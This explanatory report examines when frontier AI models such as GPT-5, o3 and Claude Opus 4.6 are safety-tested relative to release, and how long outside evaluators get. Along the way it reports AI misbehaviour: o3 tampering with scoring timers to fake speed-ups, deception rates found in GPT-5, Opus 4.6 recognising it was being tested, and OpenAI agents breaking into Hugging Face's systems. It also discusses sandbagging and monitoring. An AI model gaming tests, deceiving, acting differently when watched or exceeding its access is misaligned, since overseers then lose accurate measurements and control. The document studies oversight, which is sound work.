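# When AI models are safety-tested relative to release, and how to verify the timing

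## The steps from training to release, and where safety tests fall

Pre-deployment evaluation is safety testing done before a developer releases an AI model to the public. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this testing themselves and invite outsiders to do some. Testers look for abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also look for bad conduct by the model itself, such as lying or exceeding its instructions. Their findings can affect whether a company releases the model and with what safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

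A safety test result can inform the release decision only if it arrives before that decision and describes the model that people will use. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a result met both conditions, partly because "tested" and "released" can each refer to several events.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular kinds of work and teaches it which requests to refuse. The developer saves copies along the way, called checkpoints, and an early checkpoint can differ a good deal from a late one. The developer eventually picks one checkpoint as the final version. If users get that version in a form that does not change, it is called a snapshot.

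Some products include more than a fixed snapshot of a model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a set of models behind a router, a program that picks which model answers each question. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals from users, so part of the product kept changing after the tests.

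OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the path to public release into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests a model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what the model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, the model becomes available more broadly to people and organisations. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI tightened this process after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the post is weak evidence of how OpenAI handled earlier models.

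External deployment often happens in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners tried the model before its release in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026, went first to a limited set of organisations. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, said it would reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days, and also customers of the API (the interface through which other software calls a model). Updates follow release. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published a new system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to those two models. Each update is a new version, so who tested what, and when, has to be established again.

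This sequence suits chatbots better than agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard stages (design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring) but warns that agents make them harder to separate, because tests before deployment poorly predict what an agent will do once it is running.

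### Who tests, and for what

Developers' own teams test models during training and after release, using both automated tests and expert review, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Companies also recruit outsiders for particular testing campaigns. More than 400 external testers and experts tested GPT-5 for over 5,000 hours, some on an internal testing platform, some through the API and some in ChatGPT.

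Outside evaluators are organisations that test models developed by others. METR, a research nonprofit, studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour. The main government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by Apollo Research and UK AISI.

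Most of this outside work happens near the end of the sequence. Developers decide what access to give, and it has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). That may be changing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and one other organisation deeper access inside OpenAI. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs. METR also tests some models only after release and without the developer's involvement, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

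A capability test measures what a model can do. METR, for instance, gives models software tasks and estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. An accurate measurement requires elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. For GPT-5, OpenAI's elicitation included a "helpful-only" variant, which does not refuse dangerous requests that the public version would refuse.

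Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do. Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations on GPT-5's main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 28% for the helpful-only variant. Apollo designed the scenarios to provoke deception, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use. Red-teamers instead attack the safeguards. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that ChatGPT reads, and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI put some fixes in place before release.

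Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the same pattern of tests, fixes and more tests before a decision on release in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A fix can change the model being tested. According to a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted how its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Unless a test was repeated after that adjustment, its result applies to a slightly different model.

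### Seven dates

| Date | What it marks |
| --- | --- |
| Version fixed | The developer settles on the version it will release and stops changing it |
| Tests begin | A tester runs the first test, which may be some days after access opens |
| Tests end | The tester collects the last result that goes into its findings |
| Release decision | The people with authority over the launch decide to go ahead |
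| First internal use | The developer's staff or systems start to use the model for practical work |
| Public release | Ordinary members of the public can use the model, whatever label it carries |
| Report published | The system card or the outside evaluator's report appears |

The order of these dates varies. First internal use can come before all the others, and tests often begin before the version is final. METR kept a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. It received an early checkpoint on the 4th and another on the 7th, and learned on the 11th that the second was the final one. On the 12th, METR was warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th and dates its public report the 19th.

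METR fairly describes the whole exercise as a two-week evaluation. But except for results that plainly concern the early checkpoint, everything in the report dates from after the bug warning. METR therefore had a week at most for the tests behind those later results.

Public release is the date people are most likely to disagree about. Companies sometimes label a model "experimental" or "preview" while letting the public use it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. If the tests end after the preview opens but before the label is removed, the company can truthfully say it finished testing before the full release, even though the public was already using the model. Separate system cards for the preview and the full release help a little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites one for the GPT-5.6 preview and another for GPT-5.6. The definition in the table is based on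 who can use the model, because a label alone doesn't show how many people have it. Under that definition, a trial with chosen partners is a limited preview, and an "experimental" model that anyone can sign up for is a public release.

Some tests are hard to classify as before or after release. The GPT-5 card includes measurements of flattery from early A/B tests, in which a company gives some users a new model and compares their conversations with those of other users. The sample covered free and paid users of gpt-5-main, the fast model in the GPT-5 set, so some of the public had apparently used it before its launch without choosing to.

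### METR's test of GPT-5

The blogger miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and that OpenAI released the model on 7 August. miclchen compiled these dates from an AI model's research, with spot checks, and advises readers to consult the original sources. OpenAI's system card is dated 7 August and puts METR's work at three weeks, which is consistent with miclchen's dates but does not confirm the July one. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the work a pre-deployment evaluation but gives no dates for it.

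Going by those dates, the access window, the time an outside evaluator can use a model before its release, was 28 days. METR had 22 days to reach preliminary results, which left 6 days in which those results could change the release decision.

The first and last of these figures are upper bounds. As miclchen notes, it is unclear whether METR's access lasted until release day. The timeline also omits the release decision, which must have come on or before 7 August. If OpenAI's leaders decided on 4 August, the gap was three days, not six. However, METR could presumably have raised an alarm before 1 August if something had looked badly wrong.

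METR pointed out a more serious limit, which OpenAI reports in the system card. METR judged it unlikely that the model could greatly speed up AI research, mislead researchers or sabotage their work, or keep itself running independently of humans. If it had found otherwise, the best time for countermeasures would have passed by the time it got access, because these dangers can arise from use inside the company or from theft of the model. Testing in the six days before launch was therefore most useful against dangers that begin with public release, but METR was mainly testing for dangers that can arise earlier.

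### Five complaints that need different evidence

People who object to the timing of a safety test may have any of five complaints, and proving one rarely proves another.

Checking a complaint that a test was too short requires the dates testing began and ended, and the testers' own account of what they had no time to do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that extra days let evaluators design tests for the specific model, debug them and run them again. The length of the access window is a poor measure of testing time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. METR's test of GPT-5 meets that standard if it is counted from 10 July 2025 to the day before the model's release, which is 20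 business days counting both ends, but falls short if it is counted to 1 August, which is 17.

A test can be long enough and still end too late to affect the release decision. To show that, a critic needs the date of the decision and evidence of whether the people making it had the results and were free to act on them, such as minutes or a revised launch plan. Such records usually stay inside the company. OpenAI reports that the prompt-injection tests led to fixes, which is useful evidence that testing caused a change. The six-day gap after METR's preliminary results shows only that a change was possible.

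Outsiders can more easily establish whether testing ended after release, once both sides agree on what counts as release. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, OpenAI's red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. The model launched on 13 May, so testing continued after the launch. But it had begun about two months earlier, and some of the later testing may have covered features that OpenAI had not yet enabled.

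Showing that testers had the right version requires binding, meaning evidence that a result belongs to the exact version now in service. Dates alone can't provide this. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. Settings matter as well as checkpoints. OpenAI tested GPT-5's most dangerous abilities at a higher verbosity than API customers could choose. It also did not repeat its general safety evaluations for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses more computing power per answer, because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies". A mismatch can be deliberate and sensible, as when testers use a helpful-only variant to reveal abilities that would not show up in the public version. But if they tested an earlier checkpoint with weeks of training still to come, a critic needs to know what changed.

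The mildest complaint about timing is that the tests were finished before release and only the report was late, but a report's date can't show whether that is true. METR dates its GPT-4o report 7 August 2024, 86 days after the launch on 13 May, and only the dates of the test runs could show whether METR finished testing before the launch. A report dated on launch day also leaves open when the tests ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, is dated 17 November 2026, the day of the launch according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On 24 April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 card about how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. One of the test suites in that section comes from a 2026 paper, so OpenAI probably ran that test, and didn't just report it, long after the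 public had the model.

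## How long outside testers get before release

In the cases with published dates, outside testers have had between three working days and about four weeks with a new model before its launch, and typically about a week. These dates come from developers' system cards and testers' own reports. According to miclchen, many models were tested by outsiders for an undisclosed length of time.

miclchen's AI-assisted list runs up to GPT-5.5, and the developer or the tester confirms some of its entries directly. METR writes that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models of April 2025, puts METR's work on them at 15 days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for their potential to aid biological attacks, gives the dates of its access to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's card for that model gives the same ones. The dates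 for o1-preview and the Claude models rest on passages that miclchen quotes from system cards and METR's reports.

The working-day column counts Mondays to Fridays and ignores public holidays. It includes the first and last day of testing but not launch day.

| Model and launch | Tester | Period | Working days | Dates from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September, from first access to the end of testing | 5 | miclchen |
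| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | The 7 days before launch | 5 | METR, miclchen |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | "15 days" (OpenAI) or "three weeks" (METR) | 10 to 15 | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July to 1 August, from first access to preliminary results | 17 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September to launch | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November, from first access to preliminary results | 9 | miclchen |
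| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing from 13 November | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, the whole of its access | 6 | SecureBio, OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, limited preview 26 June 2026 | SecureBio | Before the preview; no dates in SecureBio's summary | Unknown | See below |
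| GPT-6 Astra; Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5; Gemini 3 and 4; Grok 4.x; Muse Spark | | Not checked | Not checked | |

The developers of the models in the last row may have published dates; "not checked" implies nothing either way.

### Reading the rows

The periods do not all start and end at the same events. METR's five working days with o1-preview ended when it finished testing, three days before the launch, while UK AISI's five with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran up to launch day. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure covers only the testing itself, so UK AISI may have had the model for longer. Anthropic described the Sonnet 4.5 arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround", and a paper by Stein and colleagues, which miclchen also quotes, says Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week.

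SecureBio had only six working days to test GPT-5.5, but that period ended two weeks before the date on OpenAI's system card. This gave OpenAI time to act on the results, and also to change the model. The card acknowledges that the deployed version differs slightly from the checkpoints SecureBio tested, and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the deployed version. Testers who work until just before launch are more likely to have the version that is released, but their results are less likely to affect the decision to release it.

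OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 and METR's figure of three weeks may describe the same period if OpenAI counted only working days, although neither has said so. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR had 10 or 11 working days, and its three weeks presumably include some work before or after that period.

Most of these models had several outside testers, and the table usually shows only one of them. US CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5 and one week to test Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. It has indicated that it had less than twelve days to test, and it declined to give a formal assessment. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both US CAISI and UK AISI a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. The model's card includes their biology and cyber findings in some detail but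 not the dates of the work. Sometimes the public learns the order of events but not how long the testing took. US AISI (now US CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) state in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 that they shared initial findings with the company before the release.

The summary in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes work on several checkpoints but gives no dates for it. SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards only after the limited preview opened. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models on that test refuse more than 90%.

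Two of miclchen's entries are too vague for the table. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, "in a single week", but it is unclear from the sentence miclchen quotes whether that week came before or after the launch. In early 2024, Google let outside groups query a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

### From six months to "just days"

The best-known claim about shrinking test times comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers. They had recently had "just days" for evaluations that they said would normally take several months. The Decoder's *Security testing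 under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing and o3 had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, and attributes the word "reckless" to a current tester.

The sources also criticised the content of the tests. OpenAI had promised specialised checks for whether its models could be misused, for example to help with biological weapons. These checks can require custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning, which is further training to bring out a particular ability. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this fine-tuning only on older and less capable models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still developing.

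OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that there is no common standard for fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents what it does. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards.

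The point about automation is fair for tests made up of fixed questions, because a computer can put thousands of them to a model overnight. It is weaker for the specialised work the sources had in mind, since someone has to build the dataset, run the extra training and find experts with free time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI defended the faster schedule and did not deny it.

Five days after the article, OpenAI's system card for o3 said that METR's work had "spanned 15 days". The sources could still be right. Compared with six months, 15 days is still a matter of days, and METR was only one of at least five outside groups that tested o3. The card gives no duration for the tests by Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (a security company), or the American and British government institutes. Some of these groups may have had less time than METR, and so may OpenAI's own staff. METR also worked on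 earlier checkpoints. The card says that outside assessors received the final launch candidates too, presumably for a shorter time. "Less than a week" may not refer to o3 at all, since METR had only a week with GPT-4.5 two months earlier.

The six-month figure for GPT-4 is harder to compare with other figures. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch in March 2023, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. The card does not state how long each expert had access. The six months therefore probably cover a whole testing programme, while "just days" is the time one tester had. OpenAI very likely cut its testing time, since eight people said so and the company defended the result. But comparing six months with a few days probably overstates the cut, and nothing published shows by how much.

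### GPT-4o's one-week test

Accounts of how long GPT-4o was tested before OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024 show a similar mismatch. In July 2024 the Washington Post, in a story that the Sun Journal reprinted, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The tests took one week. Three people familiar with the matter spoke to the newspaper anonymously, and one complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. According to the system card, however, outside red-teamers had started work about ten weeks before the launch.

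Both accounts can be true, because they describe different work. The red-teamers probed a series of snapshots from different stages of training, some with more complete safeguards than others. The single week was for catastrophic-risk evaluations under OpenAI's preparedness protocol. The team couldn't start these until it had the model, so it rehearsed for several weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, to be ready to begin "the moment we have the model". Someone who knew only the red-teaming dates would have greatly overestimated how long OpenAI spent on these evaluations.

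A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously to the newspaper, confirmed the one-week figure. He said that the week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features while safety work continued, and would allow more time in future.

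In April, the same team member had also agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This makes it more believable that the leaders would have acted on a bad result, because they could have done so without giving up their launch date. But the team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews a scorecard of risks and advises the leadership, that it would have limited time for its analysis.

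The complaint in the report was that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought the first time it mattered. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in the report claims the tests missed a danger.

### What testers told Axios in July 2026

Testers were still complaining about time two years later. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios does not say how many testers said this or which models they meant, so readers can't match the claim to particular rows of the table.

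The testers also complained about traffic limits, which the number of days of access doesn't reflect. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and together they soon reach the developer's cap on its traffic. If four groups share the connection equally and all need as much capacity as they can get, eight days of access gives each group the equivalent of two days alone. Large evaluations may not fit before the launch.

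Testing also costs more as the tests get bigger. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, it allowed the model up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at the narrower cyber tasks, and up to 100 million for attacks on simulated networks. The model's performance was still improving at those limits, so UK AISI would probably have measured a higher ability with higher limits.

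Good test questions can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said his company would have to buy information about such flaws to build it responsibly, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company dismissed this concern and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

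Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks short testing windows, limited access and costly benchmarks all arise because developers let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He is surely right about the first two, since the developer sets the dates and the traffic cap. It is less clear that voluntary access explains the cost of benchmarks. A legal right of access would not make an unpublished software flaw any cheaper, although a law could require the developer to pay for it.

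Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, questions the focus on the period before release, arguing that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, before any outside tester normally sees it. According to OpenAI's summary, METR concluded from its work on o3 that outsiders who test a model's abilities after training can give only limited assurances about its safety. On this view, extending the usual window from one week to two would do little about the most serious risks unless testing also started much earlier.

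### How much testing fits in a window

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 shows that days of access are only loosely related to testing effort. Over eight calendar days, three SecureBio biologists spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the model, less than one person's working week. The automated testing was much more extensive. SecureBio ran one of its benchmarks, a set of 322 questions on practical virology, at least ten times, producing more than 3,000 answers. But it did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. US CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, which included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so attempts to break the model's safeguards may have taken less than half the week.

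How much a tester can do also depends on which version of the model it receives. OpenAI turned off the content filters around GPT-5.5 for SecureBio, but the model still refused many of the tasks in a protein design test, and SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also received a "railfree" version, which lacks the trained tendency to refuse. In one test, the model had to design genetic sequences that DNA sellers' screening tools would miss. The launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. With only the launch candidate, SecureBio could have spent weeks on this test and learned much less.

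Information from the developer can matter as much as the choice of version. METR called its GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward, for reasons unrelated to time. An AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

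The table leaves out the developers' own tests, which are mostly undated. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) calls its safety evaluations before deployment "extensive". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in its safeguards and strengthening them. A week of outside testing matters much more after a few rushed days of testing by the developer than after two months of careful work. Readers usually can't tell from these documents how long or how carefully the developer tested. They know about GPT-4o's single week because insiders spoke to a newspaper.

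### A spread, with no clear trend

The table includes a model only if its developer gave an outsider access and either party then published dates. That leaves out every model that no outsider tested, which makes the industry look better than it is. But testers have more reason to mention a short testing window than a long one, because they need to warn readers about their results, and this makes the industry look worse. miclchen's list, which covers only models with a stated or approximate duration, has no entries for Meta or xAI and only one for Google. The table therefore can't give an industry average, but it does show that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly released leading models after at least one important outside tester had about a week or less to test them.

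The nine testing windows with a stated length have a median of six working days. Only GPT-5's window comes close to the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most tests. The earliest window, for o1-preview in September 2024, was five working days, and the latest, for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, was six.

The fairest comparisons keep the tester and the developer the same. METR's successive windows with OpenAI were 5 working days, 5, between 10 and 15, 17, and 9. UK AISI's with Anthropic were 5, 6 and 3, all within five months. METR's windows lengthened and then shortened, while UK AISI's are too few to show a trend. METR's longest window came four months after the Financial Times reported that testing time had shortened to days, so the shortening did not continue for METR, at least for a while.

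The Axios report could still be right that testing windows shrank again in 2026. The two dated windows from that year are short, but they are for UK AISI and SecureBio, and the table has no earlier SecureBio window for comparison. A series of dated windows for METR's work on 2026 models would be a better test. Windows probably shrank sharply once, from the long GPT-4 programme of 2022 and 2023 to the one to four weeks that followed, although the figures before and after that drop measure different things.

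## What a short test can miss

An outside evaluator with a week before release can usually run the tests it already has, read some of the results and report the obvious problems. It will struggle to work out why a test failed, get better performance out of the model, or build a test for something it didn't expect. More time makes it much easier to find problems that require patience, but doesn't help with problems the evaluator's method can't detect.

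### Where the days go

The evaluator first connects its software to the developer's interface and checks that the model works properly with the tools it will need. It then runs its existing tests, which can run mostly unattended.

People also have to read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, because a model can fail a task when a tool crashes, or pass it by cheating. According to OpenAI's summary, METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of all task attempts. In one task, the model had to make graphics-chip code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so the code appeared to take almost no time. METR scored successful cheats as zero. If it had missed them, it would have credited o3 with implausible speed-ups.

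This checking can continue after launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction made a month after release, when a better detection program flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways on a web research test. The correction lowered one score from 86.81% to 86.57%, so the first check had missed very little in this case.

After reading the transcripts, the evaluator fixes broken runs and repeats them. It tries other prompts or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, to bring out more of the model's abilities. It may also build new tests, which matters more as the old ones become too easy. Anthropic could easily rule out a need for stricter safeguards against automated AI research if a model scored below certain benchmark thresholds. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those thresholds, and the company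 then relied mainly on staff impressions and an employee survey.

Finally, the evaluator repeats tests to get reliable numbers. Tampering in 5 of 24 runs is a rate of 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 42%. Four times as many runs would roughly halve that range. If the true rate were 21%, an evaluator with time for only three runs would have about a 50% chance of seeing no tampering.

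Charnock and colleagues divide testing periods into two groups. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, using basic prompts, public benchmarks and tools they already have. In that time, evaluators usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. With at least 20 working days, they can do all three and repeat tests for statistical confidence. The finer steps in this table are rough estimates, based partly on individual cases.

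| Time before release | What usually fits | What usually drops out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three days | Automated tests that are ready to run, such as comparisons with an earlier model | Most transcript reading, repairs and better elicitation |
| One week | Some transcript reading and a few days of attacks on the safeguards | Most reruns, and adapting tests to the model |
| Three weeks | Fuller reading, some repairs and better prompts | New tests, and scaffolds built for the model |
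| 20 working days or more | Designing, debugging and repeating new tests | Problems that take months of work, or very many users, to find |

Three working days with Opus 4.6 were enough for UK AISI to find that the model was much less likely than its predecessor to sabotage safety research. The institute could presumably reuse tests from the earlier model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi considers three days too short for anything except limited automated tests. Some evaluators plan narrower assessments when they expect little time. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its GPT-6 Astra assessment after agreeing to five working days, and then got only four.

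Charnock and colleagues drew on published work and discussions with experts, and did not run an experiment in which the same team tested a model for different lengths of time. They also assume that staffing stays constant, so a longer period means more expert hours. The distinction between their two groups is probably less sharp than it sounds, since three weeks is already 15 working days. METR found o3's cheating in a period that Charnock and colleagues would class as short.

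### Evidence that time was the limit

METR warned that it had done its o3 work "over only three weeks", in a passage that miclchen quotes. After its shorter test of o1-preview in 2024, METR wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the abilities of that model and its smaller version, o1-mini, meaning it couldn't rule out that they could do much more than they did in its tests. US AISI and UK AISI called their findings on o1 preliminary and their assessment partial.

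Caveats like these are weak evidence about the length of a test, because careful evaluators would include most of them after a six-month test too. The two government institutes, for instance, mentioned test methods that were still changing and risk factors outside the scope of their evaluation. METR's remark about o3 is more useful because METR named the length of the work as a limitation.

Apollo Research's experience with Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence, because a lack of time changed what Apollo was willing to conclude. According to thezvi, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo would have needed new experiments to find out whether the model behaved well only because it had noticed the test. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected these to take "a significant amount of time", so it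 gave no formal assessment, where a less careful evaluator might have published a reassuringly low rate of deception.

Apollo's case doesn't show how many more days would have been enough. Developing a test that a model can't recognise is a research problem that could take months. An evaluator can do some of that work before it has access to the next model, but it may not know which experiments it needs until it sees how that model behaves.

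An older story suggests that some dangers take months to find. Windows Central, citing a Financial Times report on OpenAI's testing times, said a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests reported that testers found dangerous capabilities only two months in. A two-week test would have ended long before that. But this is one anonymous account, and it doesn't identify the capabilities. OpenAI recruited its outside experts over time, so perhaps the right specialist only started looking in the second month. In that case, better planning could have found them much sooner.

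Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 show how much extra effort can change a result. The company gave the model a programming task similar to the one on which o3 had cheated, and treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. The standard result must therefore have been below 214, so an evaluator who used only that scaffold would have wrongly placed the model below the 300-fold threshold.

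The passage doesn't state how long the new scaffold took to build, so it is evidence about effort and only indirectly about testing time. UK AISI's cyber tests of GPT-5.5, which ended while the model was still improving, also suggest that an evaluator who stops early will tend to underestimate what a model can do. A short test can also overstate a danger. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with more time and context are less likely to do this, because they can repeat surprising results.

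### A simple model of detection time

A small calculation can illustrate how the length of a test affects what it finds. Suppose a model has one hidden problem, and a team that works at a steady pace has the same small chance of finding it every day. If it takes 60 days to find on average, the chance of finding it within T days is

1 − e^(−T/60)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. The 60 days are an assumption, chosen to be close to the GPT-4 story. The table gives the results for several lengths of test. It also shows what happens if the team loses the first three days to set-up, or if automation or more staff let it search four times as fast.

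| Length of test | Chance of finding the problem | With three days lost to set-up | With four times the searching per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 11% | 6% | 37% |
| 15 days | 22% | 18% | 63% |
| 28 days | 37% | 34% | 85% |
| 180 days | 95% | 95% | Over 99% |

Losing three days to set-up nearly halves the chance of success in a one-week test but makes almost no difference over six months. A developer could therefore noticeably improve short tests with little effort by getting the access working before the test period begins.

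Under the same assumptions, a short test that finds nothing provides little reassurance. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that the problem exists. If the team finds nothing, that chance falls to 18% after a week, 16% after 15 days, and about 1% after 180 days.

Searching faster can make up for a shorter test. To match 180 days of work in 15, a team would need to search 12 times as fast. That is plausible for the kind of automated test that OpenAI cited in defence of its faster schedule. Anthropic's automated audits of Opus 4.6 covered thousands of transcripts, far more than a few people could read carefully in a week.

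The formula assumes that every part of the work speeds up equally, which is unlikely. Ten people can read ten times as many transcripts as one, but they can't rerun a broken test until somebody has found the fault. If the evaluator needs two weeks to design a test, running it faster doesn't help in a one-week window. According to The Decoder, the people quoted in the Financial Times report complained of too few resources as well as too little time, so OpenAI had apparently not made up for all the lost days with extra staff.

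Deeper access to the model can also replace some testing time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word need fewer repeated runs to get a precise result. But they add that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access. If a developer provides a large file of technical information for a one-week test, it may help very little because nobody will have time to study it.

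### Problems that more days won't reveal

The calculation so far assumes that the team would eventually find the problem. If its method can't detect the problem, its chance of finding it is zero, no matter how long or how fast it tests. If the team doesn't know whether its method works, even a long test that finds nothing is much less reassuring. With a 50% chance that the method can detect the problem at all, 180 days without a finding would lower the 20% figure only to about 12%.

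A longer test may not be enough to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides part of its ability. METR saw no sign of it in o3's outputs, but warned that it would not necessarily be visible there. Another month spent reading the same kind of output might not have shown whether o3 was sandbagging. Access to the model's internal reasoning would probably have helped more.

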